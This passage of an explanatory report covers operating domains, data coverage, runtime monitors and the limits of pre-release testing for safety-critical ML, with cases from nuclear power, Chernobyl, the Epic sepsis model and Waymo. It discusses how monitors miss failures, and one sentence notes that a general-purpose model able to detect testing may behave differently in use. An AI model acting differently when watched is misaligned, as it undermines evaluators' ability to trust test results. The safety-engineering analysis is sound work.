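A cell is a combination of one bin from each parameter, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 cells. Full coverage means having at least one test image in each. Some cells are impossible because distance and visibility are dependent. For example, the camera cannot pick out a runway 10 km away when visibility is 8 km. Excluding the three impossible combinations of distance and visibility, out of 36, removes 648 cells and leaves 7,128.

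That is still a lot of approaches to film or simulate, so testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. Five parameters form ten pairs, and each pair has 36 combinations of values, for a total of 360 (ignoring the three impossible ones). Each image covers ten of these combinations, so fewer than 50 well-chosen images can cover all 360.

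A pairwise test set can miss failures that depend on three or more conditions. Suppose the network fails to detect the runway only when the sun is below 10°, haze reduces visibility to under 8 km and the runway is 4 to 6 km away, because the haze scatters the low sunlight over a runway that already looks small. The test set will include every pair of these conditions, but it might not include all three in one image. It might show low sun and haze close to the runway, low sun at 4 to 6 km on a clear day, and haze at 4 to 6 km with the sun high. The network can pass all three tests and still fail whenever the three conditions coincide. There are 2,160 such three-way combinations, and 50 images can include at most 500 of them. Covering all of them would take at least 216 images, and even that set could miss a failure that depends on four conditions.

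Full coverage would catch this failure but could miss another. The table gives the sun's height but not its direction, so a landing into a low sun and one with the sun behind the aircraft fall into the same cell. If testers filmed only landings with the sun behind the aircraft, every cell could be full and the network could still fail in the glare. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that lies inside a domain as written but would lie outside if the domain had included a missing parameter. Adding the sun's direction, also in six bins, would raise the number of cells from 7,776 to 46,656.

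The last step is to turn the domain into requirements for data. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) do this for LARD, a public dataset of runway images, some synthetic and some from real footage. They translate conditions on the aircraft into image properties that people can check against the dataset.

Such a check can show that much of a dataset lies outside the domain. In the domain used by *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the aircraft must be inside exactly one runway's approach cone, the funnel of airspace from which a normal landing is possible. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, met this condition. Images from outside a domain can still be useful for training, but counting all 12,212 as evidence about the domain would overstate the amount of evidence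 by more than half. The next version of the dataset, *LARD 2.0* (2026), narrows the cone and labels each runway as inside the domain or inside an extended one.

### Measuring coverage in larger domains

Realistic domains need far more cells than the landing aid's. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) studies VerticalCAS, another system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It describes an encounter by the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the two are closest and the system's previous advice. With bins of 30 feet for altitude and one second for time, these five variables produce 55,296,000 cells.

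The researchers first cut this to 192,000 cells by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by ignoring the previous advice. They then removed cells whose vertical gap was too large for a near-collision, which they define as a gap of less than 100 feet. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second. With τ seconds left, a near-collision is therefore possible only if the current gap is at most 100 + 53τ feet, which is roughly 630 feet at ten seconds. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

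To measure coverage, Stefani and colleagues took 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations and counted the cells they fell into. The rows reached 2,001 of the 76,416 cells, or 2.6%. Those simulations were run for other purposes, so the low figure is not a fault in them, but it shows that a large dataset can leave most cells empty. The method also produces a list of the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

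According to the paper, its last reduction, of about 60%, keeps every safety-relevant combination, but this depends on the assumptions behind it. If the other aircraft can also climb or descend, the gap may close twice as fast, and the altitude limit has to widen, as the researchers acknowledge. Excluding cases where the aircraft are moving apart is harder to defend. A pilot who is safely descending away from traffic might get faulty advice from the model to climb back towards it, and the method would not require a test of that case. A cell also counts as covered if at least one scenario fell inside it, whether or not the model gave the right advice there.

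### Deriving the domain from data

Sometimes engineers know too little about the conditions to write down the ranges, let alone how they depend on one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from recorded operation instead. Around each recorded state they place a function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these functions into a single score:

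α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The score is high near any recorded state, and a new point belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using held-back valid records, so that the domain wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar records, such as 10%. If they also have examples of conditions that should be outside the domain, the method shrinks the functions near those examples until the examples score below the threshold.

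The researchers tested this on two collision-avoidance systems whose domains they already knew. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and checked the results against a million sample points. More than 99% of the points that the derived domains accepted were inside the known ones. But with the 10% setting, the derived domains accepted only 59% of the points inside the known vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of either.

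The usual alternative is to draw the smallest convex shape around the data, which also encloses any hole in the middle. In a test with a region the researchers had excluded, the convex shape wrongly accepted 55% of the points there. Their method accepted 4%, and about 0.5% once it had examples from the region.

Christensen and colleagues say that their domain shows where data is plentiful, not where operation is safe. It would include a risky manoeuvre that pilots fly every day and exclude a harmless one that nobody has recorded. They offer the method as a supplement to expert judgement, and it seems most useful for finding where actual operation differs from the experts' ranges. It is uncertain whether regulators would accept a larger role for it, since Werner and colleagues find it unclear whether EASA's guidance allows developers to derive an ODD from data at all.

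### Whether the model responds to the same conditions

The written methods describe a domain in terms that people have chosen. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that it is a mistake for engineers to rely too heavily on such descriptions. A neural network works on arrays of numbers, and the conditions that make it fail may not match anything on an engineer's list. In their example, an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. Engineers list fog and rain because people find them difficult, but a model may cope well with both and fail on something no person would notice. They say that more detail in the written domain and more training data will close some of the gaps, but may also create false confidence.

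The network in Daedalean's landing aid receives colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, so each image consists of 786,432 numbers. Five parameters leave most of an image's content undetermined, including shadows, worn runway markings and any straight road nearby, so two images from the same cell can differ in all of these.

Ryan and McDermid propose using the human description to design and train the model, then probing the trained model to find out where it actually works. Engineers would handle the gaps through safeguards elsewhere in the system, and retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous and nothing else could handle it. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the model's internal workings into conditions that a safety analyst can use, and retraining could change where the model works.

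One response is to write the description in terms closer to what the model receives. Cappi and colleagues do this with their image properties, and Werner and colleagues do it by replacing two altitudes with the difference between them. This works well for collision avoidance, where the network's inputs are a few numbers that people already understand, but less well for images, because people still choose which properties to write down.

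EASA concedes that it is impossible to specify every possible background in an image. Among other methods, it suggests comparing whole datasets statistically, using a function that assigns high probability to data resembling what is expected in operation and low probability to other data. This avoids naming each feature, but a dataset can resemble the real world overall and still lack an important background. Stefani and colleagues accept that covering the range of inputs does not guarantee uniform coverage of the model's internal representation, where two similar inputs may be far apart. They regard the two kinds of coverage as complementary.

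The human description is also worth keeping because people have to act on it. A pilot can check the visibility before an approach, and a regulator can forbid landings in fog, but neither can apply a boundary that exists only inside a network. Ryan and McDermid's objection is therefore strongest against treating coverage of the written domain as proof that the model works throughout it. If probing showed that the landing aid fails in glare, the written domain would have to include that limit in words a pilot can use, such as a ban on using the aid to land towards the sun when it is less than 10° above the horizon.

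## How limits are enforced during operation

A written limit prevents harm only if someone or something acts before the system crosses it. A pilot can obey a ban on landing towards a low sun, but some limits need a faster response than a person can give. Nuclear regulators have a detailed scheme for these, in which automatic equipment shuts down a reactor before it reaches a dangerous condition.

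### Limits and trip settings in nuclear power

In the United States, a reactor's operating licence includes technical specifications, which state the limits within which staff must run it. The rule behind them is 10 CFR 50.36, and eCFR's *Technical specifications*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, gives the current text. It requires four main types of entry:

- **Safety limits** are bounds on important quantities, such as temperature, that protect the physical barriers around radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the licence holder must shut it down, investigate the cause and wait for the regulator's permission to restart.
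- **Limiting safety system settings** are the values at which automatic equipment acts. Engineers must choose each one so that the equipment corrects the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit.
- **Limiting conditions for operation** state the least that safety equipment must be able to do while the reactor runs. If the plant falls short, staff must shut the reactor down or take a remedy that the licence allows.
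- **Surveillance requirements** are the tests, calibrations and inspections that confirm all this.

The numerical limits come from the safety analysis, a study of how the plant would behave in an accident. In an example from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, and that pressure becomes the limit in the licence. The limiting conditions also keep the analysis valid. The NRC explains that they generally require every redundant part of a safety system to be in working order, so that a single failure cannot disable the system.

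An automatic shutdown is called a trip, and the value that triggers it is the trip setting, or setpoint. As an invented example of how engineers derive a setpoint, suppose the metal cladding around the fuel reaches its safety limit when the coolant reaches 350 °C. In the fastest accident the analysis covers, the coolant heats up by 2 °C a second, and a trip takes four seconds to stop the rise. The instruments can read up to 3 °C too low. The terms in the table come from Arnholt's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2010).

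| Quantity | Calculation | Coolant temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | | 350 °C |
| Analytical limit | 350 − (4 × 2), for response time | 342 °C |
| Limiting trip setpoint | 342 − 3, for instrument error | 339 °C |
| Nominal trip setpoint | 339 − 1, for extra margin | 338 °C |

Technicians set the equipment to trip at 338 °C. If the instruments read 3 °C low, the trip starts when the coolant is at 341 °C, and the temperature peaks at 349 °C.

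The instrument error may have several sources. If the thermometer can be wrong by 2.4 °C and its electronics by 1.8 °C, the worst-case total error is 4.2 °C. Engineers often take the square root of the sum of the squares instead, which gives √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3 °C, because independent errors rarely reach their maximum in the same direction at once. If the errors have a common cause, such as heat that affects both parts, 3 °C is too low.

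Setting the trip much lower would cause unnecessary reactor shutdowns. In its guide to operating limits, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends leaving enough margin between normal operation and the trip to avoid this, with an alarm in between so that staff can act first. In the example, an alarm at 330 °C gives staff 2 minutes and 40 seconds to act if the coolant is heating up by 3 °C a minute. In the fastest accident it gives them four seconds, so the trip has to be automatic.

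The guide also recommends defining limits by values that staff can measure directly, and stating them so that a breach is obvious. If staff cannot tell whether the plant is within its limits, they should bring it to a safe state without delay.

### Chernobyl: a limit without a trip

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl had an important operating limit that staff could not easily see and that no automatic equipment enforced. The reactor was destroyed on 26 April 1986, during a test of its backup power supply. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revises the agency's first report, which relied on a Soviet account that blamed the operators almost entirely.

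The limit required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction, in the core. The number of equivalent rods in the core is called the operating reactivity margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control console calculated the margin from some 4,000 inputs, which took 10 to 15 minutes. The designers had not provided an alarm or automatic shutdown for a low margin. By 1 a.m. the margin was below the limit, as it had reportedly been for several hours the day before. Nuclear Engineering International reports later calculations that put it at eight rods at 1:22:30, shortly before the reactor's destruction, a figure the operators could not have known at the time.

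The operators thought the margin served to keep power evenly spread across the core, but it mattered for two other reasons. With few rods in the core, extra steam in the cooling water raised the reactor's power, which produced more steam. The rods were also the emergency shutdown system, and they worked badly from a fully raised position. They took 18 seconds to go in, and the graphite sections below them displaced water, which could at first speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core.

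The effect of an emergency shutdown therefore depended on the margin. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA reprints, found that a shutdown slowed the reaction strongly when the margin was about 30 rods. At 15 rods the effect was weak for the first six seconds, and at seven rods the shutdown accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds. The IAEA considers that inserting the rods was probably a decisive factor in the accident, although nobody knows for certain what started the surge in power.

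A trip could have enforced the limit in principle, because the NRC's definition of a setpoint covers computed variables as well as measured ones. But the trip would have needed a figure much less than 15 minutes old. It would also have used the same rods, so a safe setting would probably have been closer to 30 than to 15. Operators might also have bypassed the trip, because they could disable certain safety systems by connecting wires between terminals. The IAEA thinks such steps were treated lightly, both by the operators and in their procedures.

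Engineers at another plant discovered the problem with the rods in 1983, and the chief design organisation said it would restrict how far operators could raise them, but it never did. Soviet experts told the IAEA in 1986 that the rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such rule existed. The test began at 200 megawatts. According to information the IAEA later received, reactors of this type now have a 700-megawatt minimum, a display of the margin in the control room, a lock that requires two keys to bypass the emergency protection system, and additional rods that act within 2.5 seconds.

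### Monitors for learned components

A nuclear reactor trip relies on a quantity that instruments can measure and whose behaviour engineers understand. No instrument measures whether a neural network is about to miss a runway, so engineers have to monitor conditions that tend to accompany errors. A runtime monitor, a separate component, checks for these conditions while the system operates.

The simplest monitor is a range check, which compares measured conditions with the written operating domain. Its warning threshold can be calculated with the same arithmetic used for nuclear limits. Suppose the landing aid described earlier needs at least 6 km of visibility. The sensor can read 0.5 km too high, fog can reduce visibility by 0.2 km a minute, and the crew needs five minutes to switch to another way of landing. The monitor should warn the crew when the sensor reads 6 + 0.5 + (5 × 0.2) = 7.5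 km. Tesla's Full Self-Driving lacked this sort of margin in some of the low-visibility crashes described earlier.

Range checks are easy to verify, but they cover only conditions that someone has listed and that a sensor can measure. If the landing aid's domain omits the direction of the sun, a range check will not detect glare.

Out-of-distribution detectors detect inputs that differ from the training data, even in ways no one has listed. They score each input by its distance from the training examples, often using the network's internal representation, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using held-out data. The method described earlier for deriving a domain from recorded flights could serve as such a detector, but at the setting that excludes up to 10% of valid records, it could give a false alarm on one normal input in ten. A model can also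 handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones.

Uncertainty estimates use the model's own behaviour. In Monte Carlo dropout, for example, a program runs the same input through a neural network several times, switching off a random set of its internal units each time. Widely varying answers suggest that the network is unreliable on that input. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of reliability, because a network can make the same mistake every time.

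*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines such an estimate with information about the surroundings. Its example is a self-parking car that uses a neural network to detect obstacles. The analysis starts with a hazard, such as a possible collision with a pedestrian, and works back to the conditions that could lead to it, including fog, poor light and high speed. These conditions become variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. Other variables represent the completeness of the training data, the model's uncertainty and the adequacy of the tests.

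During a drive, the program uses the conditions that the sensors report to recalculate its confidence in the obstacle detector. Suppose the detector is reliable 99% of the time in dry weather and 90% of the time in rain, and it rains 20% of the time. Confidence is then 97.2% before the program has weather data and 90% once a sensor reports rain.

The researchers demonstrated the method in a driving simulator, changing the weather as the car drove. This showed that a car can calculate the score while driving. The researchers do not report how often a low score preceded a missed obstacle or how often it was a false alarm, so it is unclear whether the score would work well as a trip signal.

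They also used simulation data to refine the boundaries of the domain, but some of the resulting rules are odd. One published rule puts all speeds above about 44 km/h outside the domain, while the next, under otherwise identical conditions, puts speeds above about 57 km/h back inside it if the rain is not too heavy. Someone would need to correct such a boundary before a monitor enforced it.

### Overriding the model with a safety net

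Some systems can replace a wrong answer as well as detect it. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, build one for aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS X, the planned successor to today's warning system, takes its advice from an enormous table of possible encounters. Even a reduced version of the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while the latest versions of one widely used type of flight computer have 512 MB. Neural networks can compress the table, but they make some mistakes, and a mistake could direct a pilot towards the other aircraft. The researchers' solution has four steps:

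1. Train the networks on every entry in the table.
2. Run them on every entry again and compare their answers with the table.
3. Store the entries they got wrong, with the correct answers, in a much smaller table called the safety net.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest entry and look for it in the safety net. Use the network's answer only if the entry is not there.

Testing the networks on their own training data is right here because their whole task is to reproduce a finite table, though such a test usually makes a model look better than it is. The researchers applied the method to two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X.

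| | Advice to turn | Advice to climb or descend |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Entries left for the safety net | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit on current aircraft hardware. On a workstation's ordinary processor, they respond in less than 50 microseconds on average, and ACAS X needs only one response per second. Worse networks need a larger safety net, which increases the size of the system but does not affect its correctness.

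The guarantee applies only at the table's entries. Between entries, this system rounds to the nearest one, whereas the original tables use interpolation. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that established agreement across continuous regions, but only for two fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. Rounding also produces an answer for situations outside the table's range, so a range check has to come first.

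Scale is also a problem. The researchers estimate that a network for the full ACAS X would have to cover about 30 times as many situations for vertical advice and over 20,000 times as many for turns. Checking that the network agrees with the table is verification, but a pilot is safe only if the table's advice is also right.

Few learned components have a complete table of correct answers. For example, nobody could list every image that the landing aid's camera might produce. Without such a table, the override has to be a simpler function that is safe but not ideal, such as a brake that stops a car for any nearby object.

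An override should not depend on the component it overrides. In the parking system that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance study, the emergency brake acts when the obstacle detector reports something within a critical distance. If the detector's neural network misses a pedestrian, the brake does nothing. Uber gave up an independent override when it disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking.

### Why most alarms can be false

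Most monitors miss some problems and give some false alarms. How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how rare the problem is. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 lies outside the operating domain, and a monitor catches 95% of these but also gives a false alarm on 1% of the inputs inside it. For 100,000 inputs, the results are:

| | Outside the domain | Inside the domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
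| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| All inputs | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(outside, given an alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

The high share of false alarms in operation is easy to miss in testing. If half of the test inputs lie outside the domain, 99% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. In operation, catching more of the out-of-domain inputs hardly helps, since even if the monitor caught all 100, only 9.1% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct.

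Engineers could also require two monitors to agree. If each has the same error rates and their errors are independent, about 90 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, so 90% of alarms are correct, but the pair misses about ten real problems instead of five. Two monitors that use the same camera will probably share some errors, which reduces the benefit.

Because 91% of a single monitor's alarms are false, it is tempting for operators to dismiss them without checking. Operators who check every alarm spend most of that time on false ones. According to Christensen and colleagues, TCAS II, the current collision-warning system, often gives false alerts that add to pilots' workload.

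Designers react to false alarms too, as Uber did by adding its one-second delay before emergency braking.

The proportion of inputs outside the domain can also change suddenly. Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs a day and staff spend five minutes on each alarm. On a normal day, the 1,094 alarms take about 91 hours, enough work for 12 people on eight-hour shifts. If an unusual event raises the proportion outside the domain from 0.1% to 10%, there are 10,400 alarms and the service needs 109 people. About 91% of the alarms are now correct, but the staff have learned to expect false ones and have far less time for each. The San Francisco blackout overloaded Waymo's remote staff in a similar way.

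A monitor that is right in 9% of its alarms can still be useful if responding to a false alarm does little harm. It raises about 10.5 false alarms for every true one, so an automatic response is worthwhile if the harm it prevents in a true case is more than 10.5 times the harm it causes in a false one. Slowing a car briefly when a pedestrian may be in the road easily meets this test, but closing a hospital service may not.

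### When there is no safe state

A nuclear trip usually shuts the reactor down. This stops the chain reaction, but the fuel still needs cooling. Even in nuclear regulation, shutting down is not always the safe choice. If a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel exceeds a safety limit, a rule in the eCFR requires it to take corrective action or shut down the affected process, unless this would further reduce the margin of safety.

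An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying. If the landing aid's monitor raises an alarm when an aircraft is 4 km from the runway and travelling at 70 metres a second, the pilot has just under a minute before reaching the runway. The pilot can land by eye or climb away and try again, but has to be ready to take over and have enough fuel for another approach.

A self-driving car can stop as a fallback, but stopping can create a new hazard, as it did when many Waymo cars waited at once at junctions where the traffic lights were out. A fallback therefore needs its own operating limits, including one on how many systems can use it at the same time.

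Many AI services have no agreed safe state. Suppose a monitor finds that a model choosing patients for extra care is receiving data unlike anything in its training set. If the hospital switches the model off, patients may go without care they need, but leaving it on may give that care to the wrong patients. The hospital could ask doctors to choose instead, but only if they have the time and information to do so. A chat model can refuse a request, but refusal is safe only if the person can do without the answer.

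Limiting conditions for operation may transfer to AI systems better than automatic shutdown. The IAEA guide includes minimum staffing levels among the conditions for normal operation, and recommends stating what staff must do, and how quickly, when required safety equipment is unavailable. A robotaxi company could limit its fleet to the number of cars its remote staff can support in a citywide power cut, and withdraw cars whenever staffing falls too low to support that many. A hospital could use its model only while enough doctors are available to take over.

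These conditions reduce the dependence on alarms because they apply before anything goes wrong. They also need surveillance. Engineers can feed a monitor inputs known to lie outside the domain and count how many it catches, and staff can practise the fallback at the scale they might need. Practice should start from the conditions most likely to trigger the fallback, since Chernobyl's emergency shutdown worked well with many control rods in the core and badly with few.

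## What testing before release can and cannot show

Monitors and fallbacks handle exceptions, so a system still has to work nearly all the time within its limits, and developers test for this before release. A hospital warning system and a fleet of driverless cars both went into wide use with serious weaknesses that became apparent only later, in conditions the systems were built for.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

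Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

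Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model against 38,455 stays in their own hospital. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reports an AUC of 0.63. With the threshold for an alert set at a score of 6, the results were:

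| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the model could score well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan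 team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. In a later study that used only data from before any treatment or tests, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. But Epic's measure did not match how the model is used, since a warning helps most before a doctor suspects sepsis. An independent test before release could have exposed the mismatch. Hospitals could also have run one before switching the model on, but they commonly adopt such tools without one.

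The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the Michigan hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the change in patients may have made the model less accurate, but notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched hospital.

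Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. This time the developer's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

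The study also shows why a hospital should test the new version locally. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those settings, between 74% and 87% of alerted patients did not have sepsis. The model also has an operating limit, because its scores in the first hour are unreliable without a blood count. The study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available, and these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

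The choice of measure still changes the result. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy of the new version on 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals. When they counted each stay once, using the patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. When they instead checked each hour whether patients with high scores developed sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, lowered the hourly AUC to 0.53. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in hospitals that had tuned the model, to an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. The hourly measure is closer to the experience of staff, who have to respond to alerts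 as they arrive.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo stopped at a side street for such a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and passed the extended stop sign on the other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation, notes that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week.

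Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to make room. The features had not caused this behaviour before the update.

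Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. The company validated a fix and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

In another incident, on 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. A test of Waymo's driving software alone would have missed this failure, because the worker made the mistake.

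According to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from a federal official (Topka, 2025), Austin's school district had already asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. This operating limit would have been easy to enforce because it depends only on the time and date.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

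School buses are common on city streets, so these failures happened in conditions that Waymo's cars were meant for. But cars spend very little time near a bus that is letting children on or off, so a high mileage total provides much less evidence about school buses than it seems to. Waymo's first 100 million miles also came from earlier software.

### How long a failure-free test has to be

Suppose that a system fails in a proportion p of trials, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want this probability to be at most 5%, so that a system this bad would have at least a 95% chance of being caught:

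(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The 3/p approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They need about 4.7/p trials if one fails and about 6.3/p if two fail.

The result means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would produce a record this clean at most one time in 20. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the system is safe.

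In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, argued that showing a driverless car is as safe as human drivers could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, a developer would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. At two million miles a week, this would take more than two and a half years. Showing that the car is at least twice as safe would take 550 million miles.

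Critical equipment often has to meet far stricter targets. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists approximate failure rates for assurance levels in several industries. The last two columns of this table apply the 3/p rule to some of these rates.

| Level | Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 units running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, level A (highest) | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 3,400 years |
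| Cars, level D (highest) | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | About 340 years |
| Aviation, level B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | About 34 years |
| General industry, level 1 (lowest) | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 4 months |
| Aviation, level D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |

Testing can establish the rates in the bottom two rows, but not those in the top two. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued in 1993 that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability of the most critical software. Lohn points out that some standards do not use failure rates for software at all, which is one reason aviation relies heavily on evidence about how developers built the software.

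The Epic model's errors were so common that testing it on a few hundred well-chosen patients would have revealed them.

### What the calculation assumes

The 3/p rule applies only if the trials resemble actual use, including how often each condition occurs. Epic's own test did not meet this condition because it included scores from after doctors had acted. A mismatch can also develop gradually. In Lohn's experiments, image classifiers' performance fell steadily as the images became less like the training data, with no sharp boundary at which testers would notice a problem. A general-purpose model that can detect that it is being tested also fails the condition, because it may behave differently in use.

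The trials must also be independent. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images a second needs an accuracy of 99.999997% per image to reach even aviation's target of one failure in 1,000 hours. By the 3/p rule, testing for that accuracy takes about 108 million images, which a camera would collect in 3,000 hours. But consecutive images are nearly identical. Suppose the landing aid described earlier films three-minute approaches. Each approach produces 1,800 images, and the network may fail on most of them if the sun is shining into the camera. The 108 million images come from 60,000 approaches, so for failures of this kind the number of independent trials is closer to 60,000. It is smaller still if all the approaches were to a few airports in the same summer.

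Finally, the system must stay the same. The recall report dates Waymo's faulty release to 20 August 2025 and the first release with the fix to 5 November, 11 weeks later. A version driven two million miles a week for 11 weeks accumulates 22 million miles. If no deaths occur in those miles, the 3/p rule excludes only rates of about 14 deaths per 100 million miles or more, which is more than 12 times the human rate in the example. To claim anything stronger, the developer has to argue that evidence from earlier versions still applies.

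That argument is often reasonable, since most updates change only part of a system. But an update can also make evidence out of date for parts that engineers did not edit. Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do, and the fault appeared in how its cars make way for buses.

### Adding prior evidence

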